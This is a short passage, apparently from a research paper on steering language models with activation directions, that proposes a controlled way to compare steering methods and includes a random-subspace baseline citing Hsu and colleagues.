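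A controlled comparison would build every direction from the same prompts, layer and token position, and give each method the same freedom to vary its strength. It would compare the methods at an equal amount of off-target change, scoring the model's written answers rather than the loss used to compute the gradients. It should also include a random subspace with a learned strength, since Hsu and colleagues found that even random directions can steer well when their strength is learned.
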